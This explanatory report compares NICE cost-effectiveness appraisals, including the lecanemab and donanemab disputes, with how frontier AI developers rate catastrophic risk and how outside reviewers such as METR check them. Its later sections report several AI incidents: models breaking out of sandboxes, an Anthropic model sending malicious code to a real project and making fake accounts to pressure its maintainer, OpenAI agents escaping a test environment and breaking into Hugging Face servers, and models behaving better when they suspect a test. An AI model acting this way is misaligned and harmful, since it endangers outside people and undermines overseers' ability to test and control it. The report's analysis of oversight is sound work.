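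It is also unclear which company figure the survey used for comparison. Companies often revise their base case between the first and last meetings. If some companies compared the committee's ICER with the one in their original submission, any concessions they made later would make the committee look closer to the reviewers. The loss of technical engagement could have a similar effect, because companies now have less chance to concede a point before the committee sees their figure.

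The most basic problem is that a committee can side with the reviewers because they are right. The reviewers see the company's case before producing their own figure, correct its errors, and do not profit from a low ICER, so a neutral committee would probably end up closer to them more often than not. To show excessive caution, the ABPI would need cases in which the reviewers' assumptions proved too pessimistic. The few checks against later data include some such cases, notably for immunotherapies, but also cases in which NHS patients did worse than either side's trial-based model implied.

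In their study of thresholds, Taylor and colleagues could assign a threshold to only 219 of 529 decisions. For 98 of the 219, the guidance recorded only that the medicine met the end-of-life rules, which allowed ICERs of up to £50,000. The researchers entered £27,000 for each of these to make them comparable with later decisions, so much of the higher average in the earlier periods depends on a figure they chose. Without the 98, the average still fell, but the shift in the distribution of thresholds was no longer statistically significant. Committees have also become more likely to state a threshold, and they may be most inclined to do so when they need to explain a low one.

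Other results in the ABPI's survey suggest that committees accept some uncertain evidence. Committees rejected an indirect measure of benefit, such as tumour growth used in place of survival, in only one appraisal. They accepted carers' quality of life, at least in part, in eight of the nine cases where companies included it in the ICER. Refusals also fell, from six of 45 appraisals in 2023/24 to three of 47 in 2024/25, while committees moved closer to the reviewers' figures. Companies may have avoided refusal by cutting their prices, in which case the caution affected what the NHS paid more than which treatments patients could get.

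### The case that NICE is too lenient

In *NICE's new methods*, an analysis written for the BMJ after the manual appeared, three academics in bioethics, philosophy and health economics make nearly the opposite complaint. They argue that NICE has moved from protecting the NHS budget to helping new products into use, and that this harms other patients.

Part of their argument is about evidence. NICE used to refuse medicines whose benefit companies had not reliably shown. It rejected the flu drug amantadine twice for this reason, although the drug looked cheap for the benefit it might bring. The 2022 manual allows non-randomised studies as the main clinical evidence, though it describes them as having a "high risk of bias". It also makes managed access the normal route for promising medicines with unproven value. If such a medicine works less well than hoped, the NHS has to renegotiate the price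 or withdraw it. In an early scheme for multiple sclerosis drugs, disappointing results led to neither a lower price nor withdrawal.

On this view, a reviewer may be as strict as ever and still have less effect. If the review group shows that nobody knows how well a medicine works, the committee can agree with the group and still fund the medicine.

The other part concerns the threshold. Severity weights raised the old upper limit of £30,000 per QALY to the equivalent of £36,000 or £51,000, and they raise the new limit of £35,000 to the equivalent of £42,000 or £59,500. NICE applies these weights only to patients who gain from the medicine. If the NHS pays for a cancer drug by cutting palliative care, a QALY gained by the drug's recipients may count 1.7 times as much as one lost by dying patients. The academics call this unfair and illogical, and it is hard to see a good answer, since both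 groups are severely ill. The practical difficulty is that nobody knows which services the NHS cuts.

The central question is how much health is lost through those cuts. The most influential estimate, by the University of York economist Karl Claxton and colleagues, was £12,936 per QALY. The health department raised it to £15,000 in 2016 prices, according to a footnote in ABPI's *Why the government must urgently raise the NICE cost-effectiveness threshold*. Prices have risen by more than a third since, so the equivalent today is about £20,000. The same footnotes cite the Treasury's value of £70,000 per QALY, which the industry uses to argue that NICE's range is too low. The Treasury's figure is an estimate of what a QALY is worth to society, which is relevant to how large the NHS budget should be. A committee spending the existing budget needs an estimate of what that budget can buy, which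 is what Claxton's figure provides.

Naci, Murphy and colleagues applied this reasoning to NICE's decisions in *Population-health impact of new drugs* (Lancet, 2024). They estimated that medicines NICE recommended between 2000 and 2020 cost the NHS an extra £75.1 billion and gained 3.75 million QALYs, and that the same money would have gained about 5 million QALYs in other services. That implies an average of about £20,000 per QALY for the medicines, the bottom of NICE's range, and about £15,000 for other services. The net loss disappears if other services need more than £20,000 to produce a QALY, so the conclusion depends heavily on the estimate of what those services would have gained, which is the hardest to check.

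York's economists have a stake in a strict system, though it is smaller and less direct than the industry's stake in a loose one. The university has a contract to review submissions for NICE, and Claire Rothery, who helps lead that work, contributed to the 2022 methods review, according to the University of York's *Behind the NICE Curtain* (2026).

Both complaints could be right, because committees could be too pessimistic about individual inputs and still pay too much per QALY. Excessive caution would then partly offset a threshold that is too high, but it would penalise medicines with thin evidence, including some that are good value. Committees would still approve a well-studied medicine with an ICER of £29,000, which would displace more health among other patients than it provides.

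### What the higher threshold has changed

The April 2026 threshold increase addressed part of the industry's complaint but did not change how anyone reviews a model. A committee that still prefers the bottom of the range now applies £25,000, slightly more than the average Taylor and colleagues found for 2022–2024.

The industry's early counts of extra recommendations are much higher than the three to five a year that NICE expected. The ABPI counted nine treatments that NICE approved in the first three months and that would otherwise have been unavailable (*Access*, July 2026). In a report published on 19 November, it estimated that 15,000 patients a year could benefit from higher thresholds, according to Marshall's *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say* (2026).

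The first quarter was probably unusual. Some companies had been waiting for the change, and NICE paused at least one appraisal at the company's request until it could apply the new figures, so several decisions would have arrived together. The ABPI's count also assumes that these companies would not have cut their prices to meet the old threshold, though companies have often done so after a negative draft. For any medicine whose maker would have cut its price, the NHS paid more under the higher threshold and patients gained nothing extra.

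A count of patients who benefit also leaves out those who lose. A critic quoted in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE medicines thresholds* expected the NHS to be "losing more than we gain". The Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, noted that as of 19 December 2025 the government had not published an estimate of the cost to the NHS. The trust cited an official forecast that each 5% increase in spending on branded medicines would cost £700 million. At £30,000 per QALY, that sum would buy about 23,000 QALYs. If the money came out of services that produce a QALY for £20,000, patients who use those services would lose 35,000 QALYs.

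For medicines whose price is already fixed, the higher threshold means that more of the reviewers' objections can be right without changing the decision. In the survival example, the committee could recommend the medicine under the old upper limit only if it believed the treatment effect lasted for life. Under the new limit, an effect lasting about 5.6 years is enough.

But companies set their prices with the threshold in mind, so the ICERs in new submissions will probably rise towards the new limit. The reviewers' changes will then push ICERs past it as often as before. Each dispute also involves more money, because an extra 0.1 QALYs in the model now justifies up to £3,500 more per patient instead of £3,000.

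## 2024 to 2026, the disputed review of the Alzheimer's drugs lecanemab and donanemab

Lecanemab, made by Eisai, and donanemab, made by Eli Lilly, are antibodies that remove amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Older drugs only ease symptoms, but these two slow the decline a little. The UK licensed both in 2024 for people with mild dementia or mild cognitive impairment, meaning memory or thinking problems that do not yet disrupt daily life. NICE rejected each drug three times before appeals reopened both cases in March 2026.

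Before treatment, patients need a lumbar puncture or brain scan to confirm that they have amyloid, and a genetic test, because the licences exclude people with two copies of the APOE4 gene variant. They then receive lecanemab by drip every two weeks until they reach moderate dementia, or donanemab every four weeks for up to 18 months. Both drugs can cause swelling or small bleeds in the brain, so patients also need repeated MRI scans.

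### What the trials measured

The main lecanemab trial compared the drug with a placebo in 1,795 people over 18 months. Its main outcome was the CDR-SB, a score for memory, judgement, personal care and three other areas. The score rises as the patient gets worse, and the smallest possible step is half a point. NICE's *Lecanemab for treating mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia* (2025) reports that patients on placebo worsened by 1.66 points and those on lecanemab by 1.21, a difference of 0.45 points, or 27%. In the group covered by the licence, the difference was 0.58 points. For donanemab, NICE's *Donanemab for treating mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia* (2025) reports a difference of 0.70 points, or 29%, in a trial of 1,736 people over 76 weeks.

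The Faculty of Public Health, a professional body, questioned whether patients would notice the benefit. It cited research that put the smallest meaningful difference at 0.98 points for mild cognitive impairment and 1.63 for mild dementia. Patients on placebo worsened by 1.66 points over 18 months, so a drug would have had to prevent between 59% and 98% of their decline to reach these thresholds. Clinical and patient experts said that a delay of four to six months gives people more time to drive, socialise and live independently. The committee accepted that both effects were meaningful, but called them small.

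The Faculty also noted that 26.4% of patients on lecanemab had infusion reactions, against 7.4% on placebo, so some patients could have guessed which treatment they were getting. Lilly tested for this problem in its own trials by leaving out results recorded after such reactions, which reassured the reviewers.

### Where the companies and the reviewers disagreed

Both companies modelled the disease in five states: mild cognitive impairment, mild, moderate and severe dementia, and death. The committee accepted this structure. By its third meeting, in May 2025, the companies had conceded many points. The main disputes left over lecanemab, which NICE had assigned to the review group Kleijnen Systematic Reviews, were these:

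| Assumption | Eisai | Review group | Effect of the group's choice on the ICER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit after stopping treatment | Fades over nearly eight years as amyloid returns, because the drug works by clearing amyloid | Gone four or five years after stopping, because the link between amyloid and symptoms is uncertain | Not published |
| Moving straight from mild to severe dementia | Rarer on the drug; otherwise the model would show less benefit than the trial | Unaffected by the drug; the trial showed no significant difference | Up |
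| Treatment in a care home | Everyone stops; experts called continuing bad practice | Half continue; the experts may have misunderstood the question | Not published |
| Cost of one infusion | £139, from three health professionals' estimates | £432, from NHS England, to allow for reactions and complex needs | Up, large |
| Checking whether the disease has progressed | No extra visits; staff can do it at infusions | A visit every six months; the checks need more staff time | Not published |
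| People tested but found ineligible | 28.8%, as in the trial | 43.1%, from a report by NICE's HTA Lab | Not published |

Donanemab's reviewers disagreed with Lilly on some of the same points:

| Assumption | Lilly | Review group | Effect of the group's choice on the ICER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients starting with mild cognitive impairment | 38%, from an expert's estimate | 20.4%, as in the trial | Not published |
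| Relative risk of death in mild, moderate and severe dementia | 1.79, 1.75 and 3.41, from a US patient database | 2.4, 3.1 and 6.6, from a study of people aged 80 in the same database | Not published |
| Full benefit | 5.5 years from the start, based on how fast amyloid returns | 4 years, based on patients who stopped early | Not published |
| Fading of the benefit | 9 more years | 5 more years, because people with low amyloid began to decline after four to five years | Not published |
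| Cost of one infusion | £208, the price of a simple chemotherapy infusion | £432, from NHS England | Up, large |
| Carers' quality of life | From the public's ratings of written descriptions of caring | From carers' own EQ-5D answers in a European study | The largest of all |

Lilly's 38% came from the expert advising the lecanemab reviewers, and Eisai took its 20.4% from Lilly's trial. Lilly had earlier used 70%, arguing that doctors would start treatment sooner so that patients could finish the course. An NHS England adviser thought earlier treatment was very unlikely in the short term.

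The committee agreed with the reviewers on every row of the donanemab table and most rows of the lecanemab table. It accepted Eisai's figure for ineligible patients and let Eisai's model include brief improvements in the disease, although removing them would have raised the ICER substantially. On care homes, it went further than the reviewers and assumed that entering one would not end treatment, partly for fairness, because access to care homes is unequal.

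| ICER | Lecanemab | Donanemab |
|---|---|---|
| Company | £29,706 | about £27,000 |
| Review group | £82,719 | about £68,000 |
| Committee | £93,769 | about £69,000 |

The committee's ICER for lecanemab was higher than the reviewers', probably because of the care-home assumption and a different source of data on carers' quality of life. The committee also used a higher price for the genetic test, but that made little difference.

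Because of the uncertainty, the committee set an acceptable ICER of around £20,000 for both drugs, and even the companies' own estimates were above that. The committee described the reviewers' assumptions about how long donanemab works as possibly optimistic, so the industry's complaint that committees count uncertainty twice fits this case poorly.

### How long the benefit lasts

Nobody has the data to establish how long the drugs' benefit lasts. Patients on placebo could switch to the drugs after 18 months, so no randomised comparison exists beyond that point. Both companies used amyloid levels to estimate the duration. Eisai assumed that amyloid returns at 2.6 units a year on the standard scale, and that the benefit disappears as the level rises from 30 to 50. Clinicians disagree about how closely amyloid tracks symptoms, so the committee had to judge which assumption was more reasonable.

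New evidence narrowed the disagreement over donanemab. Lilly submitted up to three years of follow-up, in which patients who had stopped after six months because their amyloid had cleared were still benefiting 2.5 years later. The reviewers then raised their assumption about how long the full benefit lasts after treatment from one year to 2.5. However, the patients who stopped at six months had responded best to the drug, so they may not be typical.

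In November 2026 Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Morbus Alzheimer* (2026) reported that lecanemab's effect may persist over five years. If the result comes from the same trial, it has no placebo comparison after 18 months either. It would also provide little evidence about how patients decline after stopping treatment, which was the subject of the dispute.

### The price of an infusion

The NHS had no price for infusing these drugs. Each infusion takes an hour, plus half an hour of observation, but Eisai's estimate of £139 covered about 31 minutes of staff time because one nurse can look after several patients. NHS England first proposed £565, then £432. It reached the second figure by taking the average price of antibody infusions for other diseases, £361, and adding 10%, as it had for COVID-19 patients, plus inflation. The companies objected that COVID-19 costs were irrelevant. Eisai also calculated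 that leaving out rarely used billing codes would cut NHS England's figure to roughly £300.

This mattered because, over the 76 weeks of the donanemab trial, a patient would need 39 infusions of lecanemab or 20 of donanemab. The last two rows of the table give the QALYs needed to justify the infusions alone at £20,000 per QALY, excluding the price of the drug, the cost of scans and any savings on later care.

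| | Lecanemab | Donanemab |
|---|---|---|
| Infusion cost, company's figure | £5,421 | £4,160 |
| Infusion cost at £432 | £16,848 | £8,640 |
| QALYs needed, company's figure | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| QALYs needed at £432 | 0.84 | 0.43 |

For lecanemab, 0.84 QALYs is about ten months in full health, which is a lot to expect from a drug that delays decline by four to six months. The companies said their drugs might not be cost effective even if free, under some combinations of assumptions that used NHS England's cost. A confidential discount, the usual way to settle such disputes, might therefore not be enough.

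The staff time is a factual question, but the choice of which costs to count depends partly on rules. Under its manual, NICE prefers NHS prices where they exist, and NHS England would decide what hospitals receive. NHS England's estimate is therefore hard to reject, even if a hospital could do the work for less.

NHS England's £432 figure, one of the most influential numbers the committee considered, also received less independent checking than the companies' evidence and was never properly reviewed. Donanemab's reviewers at first could not verify NHS England's figures and used them only in a scenario, but later put the £432 in their base case. When NHS England eventually sent its supporting workbook, NICE invited the reviewers to comment, but they did not. NICE's *Advice on donanemab for treating mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia* (2026), the decision on Lilly's appeal, reports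 a NICE official's later explanation that this was not the reviewers' area of expertise.

### What counts as a carer's health

Lilly argued that the EQ-5D misses much of the strain of caring, because three of its five questions (on mobility, self-care and usual activities) have little to do with that strain. Lilly instead wrote descriptions of carers' lives and, in two studies, asked 404 members of the public how much length of life they would give up to avoid living that way. By this method, a spouse's utility fell by more than half as the patient progressed from mild cognitive impairment to severe dementia. In the European study that the reviewers used, carers of people with severe dementia lost 0.05 in utility.

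Both sides assumed 1.8 carers per patient, which magnifies the difference between their estimates. If a carer's quality-of-life score falls from 0.8 to 0.4, each year of severe dementia that the drug prevents gains carers 0.72 QALYs, compared with 0.09 on the reviewers' figure. The committee found Lilly's numbers implausible because they implied that a spouse lost almost as much quality of life as the patient when the disease went from moderate to severe.

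The committee also held that many of the burdens carers described are not health effects. NICE later gave examples, including lost time to themselves, effects on work, and having to take over the driving. More data cannot settle whether the NHS should pay to relieve such burdens, because that is a question of value. But Lilly had reason to question whether the EQ-5D detects damage to carers' health, which is a factual matter. In the European study, carers of people with mild dementia reported better health than other people of the same age and sex, either because healthier people become carers or because the questionnaire misses something.

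The two sides also disagreed about unpaid care, which Lilly valued at nearly £21 billion a year across the UK, half the total cost of dementia. NICE's rules let a committee consider unpaid care only if the NHS or social services would otherwise provide it. Lilly submitted a scenario that included these costs, but the committee did not discuss it in the guidance.

### What outsiders cannot check

NICE withholds results or inputs at about ten points in the lecanemab guidance, mostly at Eisai's request. The withheld items include quality-of-life results from the trial, the time patients spent in each stage of the disease, and the number who went straight from mild to severe dementia. The donanemab guidance omits the drug's list price, its effect in the licensed group, and the three-year results. Both documents omit the discounts, the QALYs gained and the extra costs.

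People outside the appraisal therefore cannot recalculate any of the six ICERs or work out how much each assumption contributed to the gap. They also cannot judge the dispute over severe dementia. Eisai said its model matched the trial and the reviewers disagreed, but the figures that would show who was right are confidential. The right to run models, which Eisai won in 2008 over an earlier Alzheimer's drug, covers only participants in the appraisal.

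### Three rejections and two appeals

NICE published its first draft guidance against lecanemab in August 2024 and its second drafts against both drugs in March 2025. On 19 June 2025 it issued final draft guidance, which companies can still appeal. *NHS watchdog to review evidence on two pioneering Alzheimer's drugs*, a news report reposted on Newswav, put the drugs' cost at five to six times NICE's usual threshold. The final ICERs were lower, at about 3.5 and 4.7 times the £20,000 the committee would accept.

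The committee also refused managed access. The companies offered no new placebo comparison, and the committee thought further data were unlikely to show a much larger benefit. Some of the competing assumptions about how the benefit fades would also take longer to test than managed access allows.

NICE warned that the drugs "could displace other essential treatments and services", according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE rejects Alzheimer's disease drugs for third time* (2025). Lilly said the decision ignored much of donanemab's value to patients, carers and the health system. Eisai wanted "an immediate overhaul" of how NICE appraises early Alzheimer's drugs, according to pharmaphorum's *Dismay but little surprise as NICE rejects Alzheimer's drugs*. The Alzheimer's Society was deeply disappointed but focused on the NHS's capacity to diagnose people early enough to benefit, according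 to Alzheimer Europe's *NICE publishes final guidance recommending against routine NHS use*.

Both companies appealed, and panels heard the cases in January 2026. The panel in Lilly's case ruled on these complaints, among others:

| Lilly's complaint | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Too little time to examine NHS England's infusion costs | Upheld |
| No chance to answer the reviewers' criticism of the long-term data | Upheld |
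| NICE's distinction between quality of life and health-related quality of life | Dismissed |
| Poor explanation for rejecting Lilly's infusion cost | Dismissed |

Lilly received the infusion workbook, with hundreds or thousands of billing codes, four days before the third meeting. A specialist firm later spent 58 hours checking it and, according to Lilly, found errors, including inflation counted twice. NICE argued that the workbook only explained an existing estimate and that Lilly had never asked for a delay. The panel replied that the workbook had been decisive, because the committee was undecided until it saw it.

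The other successful complaint was about the meeting. A Lilly representative said she had repeatedly raised her hand to discuss the long-term data and been refused. NICE officials did not recall a request to speak. The panel ruled that the chair should have invited Lilly to correct factual errors. The panel did not decide in either ruling what an infusion costs or how long donanemab works, so both questions went back to the committee.

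The panel hearing Eisai's appeal also sided with the company on infusion costs and found fault with the committee's assessment of carers' utilities, according to Alzheimer Europe's *NICE to reconsider lecanemab and donanemab following successful appeals* (2026). The charity Alzheimer's Research UK welcomed the rulings, The Hippocratic Post reported.

### The fourth meetings

NICE opened another consultation on 31 March 2026. *NICE opens consultation on previously-rejected Alzheimer's treatments donanemab and lecanemab* (The Pharmaceutical Journal, 2026) reports that, for donanemab, the consultation covered the infusion workbook and the reviewers' criticism of the long-term data, and that the committee also had to reconsider carers' utilities and unpaid care. One of the companies expected the committee to apply the new threshold range of £25,000 to £35,000.

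That range alone would not be enough to get either drug recommended. Under the June 2025 assumptions, the committee's ICERs are about 2 and 2.7 times the new upper limit. But the companies' figures now fall inside the range, so the remaining disputes could decide the outcome.

The committee was due to discuss lecanemab on 10 June. Marshall (2026) reported in *Pharmaceutical companies in talks with NICE about access to Alzheimer's drugs* that, by 30 July, NICE's committees had met about both drugs for a fourth time and both companies were in talks with NICE. The talks could concern price, new evidence or both.

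Other countries have also refused to pay for the drugs. Spain rejected the companies' objections in October and kept both drugs out of its public health system, according to Redacción Médica's *Sanidad mantiene su rechazo a financiar los fármacos para el alzhéimer* (2026). Denmark's medicines council refused to recommend donanemab on 25 November, citing the risk of serious side effects and doubt about how much it delays decline, as B.T.'s *Medicinrådet anbefaler ikke Eli Lilly-medicin mod Alzheimers* (2026) reported. These decisions suggest that NICE is not unusually harsh, though they do not confirm its ICERs.

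In early November the NHS still did not routinely fund either drug. Former prime minister David Cameron, joined by 48 dementia specialists and former health ministers, called for a dedicated dementia drugs fund and a maximum 18-week wait for diagnosis, according to BriefTea's *David Cameron Demands NHS Ends Dementia Drug Block*, a summary of a Telegraph report. A separate fund could pay for the drugs regardless of their ICERs, as the original Cancer Drugs Fund did.

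## 2025 and 2026, what frontier AI developers submit on risk and who checks it

Outsiders could not see every input to the lecanemab appraisal, but they knew that Eisai's ICER was £29,706 and the review group's was £82,719. AI risk submissions rarely contain a comparable figure. They come from frontier AI developers, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. California law counts a company as a frontier developer if it has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The developers argue that the risk of a catastrophe is acceptable, for instance that a model is unlikely to help someone build a biological weapon. They report many test results, but usually state their conclusion as a word such as "low".

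### Ratings without a formula

Developers publish three main kinds of document. A safety framework commits the developer to test for certain dangerous abilities and to add safeguards if it finds them. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, reports in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that most frameworks include a systematic process for identifying extreme cyber risks. A system card accompanies a new model and reports how the model performed in tests. A risk report covers the overall danger from a developer's models, including those it uses only internally. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months.

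One of the risks Anthropic rates is that a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, will contribute to a catastrophe.

| Date | Model | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
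| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Low |

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) gave the first of these ratings in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which they wrote as practice for obligations the company might later face under its own policy. Anthropic (2026) gave the June rating as "low" in the system card's summary and "very low" in the body, then corrected the summary on 25 June. Nobody outside Anthropic could have worked out which rating was the mistake, whereas anyone with the rivaroxaban model could check the reviewers' correction from £55,106 to £62,568.

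By August the rating for the same model had gone up. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. In the system card for the next version, 5.1, Anthropic again attributed the change to greater uncertainty after those incidents. That is a sensible reason to raise a rating, but readers cannot tell whether the estimated risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

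The test results do not explain the ratings either. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate the model, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in only 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic may have had good reason to keep the rating at "low", because Mythos 5.2 also more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested, which makes its behaviour in tests a poorer guide to its behaviour elsewhere. But Anthropic published no rule for weighing the lower rate against the increased suspicion.

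Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* comes closest to a formula. It divides misalignment into three kinds and makes separate claims about the danger from each and about Anthropic's chances of preventing catastrophic harm.

| Kind of misalignment | Danger | Would Anthropic prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe, in all contexts | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
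| Unknown, severe, in some contexts only | Expected harm is low | Likely |

Anthropic's wording is compatible with very different levels of risk, as some invented figures show. For severe misalignment in all contexts, "very unlikely" could mean one chance in 100 or one in 10,000, and "somewhat likely" could mean that Anthropic would prevent the harm 55% or 80% of the time. Multiplying the chance of such misalignment by the chance that Anthropic fails to prevent the harm gives 0.45% with the more worrying figures and 0.002% with the less worrying ones, a 225-fold difference.

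Other developers also use categories. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous abilities into "High" and "Critical", and Google DeepMind defines "critical capability levels". These categories describe what a model can do and trigger safeguards, but they don't estimate the probability of harm.

Developers also set the level of risk that calls for more safeguards. Anthropic's trigger for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous actors, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic said in August that its models might significantly help such actors but did not meet the new definition. The new wording may describe the danger better, but the equivalent in medicine would be a manufacturer changing NICE's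 threshold.

### One review from draft to publication

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's submissions. Its first review was *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The next, of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, shows the process best because METR published one version on Anthropic's original draft and another on the revision.

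Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to commit sabotage, meaning actions the model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered eight ways this could happen, such as the model hiding weaknesses in code or copying itself to outside computers. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on 11 February Anthropic gave METR the full draft of its risk report, including five passages that it withheld from the public. It also supplied a draft of its internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. METR had already measured how well the model handled long software tasks.

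One of METR's two major objections was that Anthropic's evidence of good behaviour came largely from invented scenarios, and the model might behave better if it recognised them as tests. METR also knew of misbehaviour in other settings. In its own measurements it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it had not checked the two models in the same way.

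The other objection was that Anthropic had little evidence about the limits of the model's abilities. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and reported that none of them thought Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Three had at first said this was likely and two that it was already possible, but they changed their answers after Anthropic contacted them about it.

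METR sent Anthropic a draft of its review on 25 February, and Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March. METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. One of the significant objections was that Anthropic had assumed misalignment would come mainly from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, although earlier stages of training might also cause it. The other was that Anthropic had not said clearly enough which abilities a model would need for sabotage. METR rated the same 15 claims in both versions:

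| METR's assessment of the 15 claims | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | 9 | 10 |
| Mostly agree | 5 | 4 |
| Uncertain | 1 | 1 |
| Significant problem in the reasoning | 8 | 7 |

METR moved to "agree" on the claim that Anthropic's training was relatively unlikely to give a model dangerous goals, but remained uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide such goals from Anthropic's tests. It kept both major objections. In both versions of the review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible".

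Anthropic therefore changed its argument in response to the review but kept its rating. METR classed its remaining objections as too weak to overturn that rating, but it had to rely on judgement because it had no calculation in which to replace the survey result and see how the risk changed. When Fleeman and colleagues reviewed eribulin, they could show that one assumption changed the ICER by £14,621.

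METR also wrote that it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That evidence is relevant, but a developer cannot have it when deciding whether to release a model.

### Accepting the conclusion but not the evidence

METR went further in its next review, which examined Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. METR (2026) found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on that evidence alone. It still agreed, because its own tests and the absence of reports that the model had automated any key field supported the conclusion.

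The evidence was again the survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest answer employees could choose was a chance of less than 50%. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 45% would have given the same answers as 16 who each put it at 1%. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

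METR also found, by asking about the survey, that one of the five employees Anthropic had contacted never directly withdrew the original answer. Anthropic had counted that person as thinking the model fell short. The accurate result was 15 employees below 50% and one without a direct answer. METR removed the objection from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct this.

Buxton and Akehurst proposed that a submission to NICE should fail if it does not prove its case, even if the reviewers have better evidence. METR was more lenient. It was reporting on the actual risk, not ruling on an application, so it could hardly ignore what it knew. But this gives the developer less reason to improve its evidence next time.

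### Access and the right to publish

How much METR sees depends on its agreement with the developer. For both reviews of Opus 4.6, Anthropic could redact confidential information and veto publication. It did not use the veto, and the only redaction was to one minor point in the sabotage review, which METR reworded to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model.

METR published two reviews of the August 2026 report under different conditions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe a fairly light review based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic again had a veto, and the reviewers changed no conclusions while Anthropic checked the text.

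The second review had much better access, including extensive non-public data on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is the clearest disagreement in the series, and it came from the review with the most data. One comparison cannot show that better access led to the disagreement, since the models had also become more capable.

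Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, gained the power to demand an outside audit of the risk reports. It had not used that power when The Next Web wrote about the August report.

METR has also made its own assessment. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the danger from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Like NICE's early assessment groups, METR did not start from a developer's argument. The assessment was a pilot, and the companies chose to take part.

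### A government test that went wrong

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models directly, often before release. Its tests measure particular abilities rather than overall risk, but one of them revealed behaviour that mattered to a developer's rating.

In a hacking exercise, the institute had Mythos 5 try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on, as they usually did then, and Anthropic's cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

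The institute published its first account on 4 August, but Anthropic had not reviewed the records of the runs when it issued its August risk report. The two published fuller investigations together in October. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, attacks were no less frequent.

The result is a count, which is more useful to a reviewer than a rating because someone with the same model and set-up could try to repeat it. The count does not measure how often the model behaves this way in ordinary use, where the safeguards are on and the model has not been told to hack anything.

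### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside reviewers also depend on employees who can answer their questions. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published its findings in late August.

On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. They were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

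*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, an Associated Press report (Chan, 2026), describes a letter in which the researchers gave their side to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to the way he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed that OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. They feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety, and they urged the company to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors.

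OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. It has not said what information the researchers shared, so outsiders cannot tell whether the researchers broke a reasonable confidentiality rule or did what an outside investigation required. Either way, employees now have a reason to say less when METR asks them questions.

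### What the law requires

Governments have begun to regulate these submissions, mostly by requiring developers to publish documents and report incidents.

| Rules | In force | Main duties | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | AI Act duties since August 2025 | Signatories assess and reduce major risks and report to the EU's AI Office | Independent evaluators, with exceptions |
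| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days | None required |
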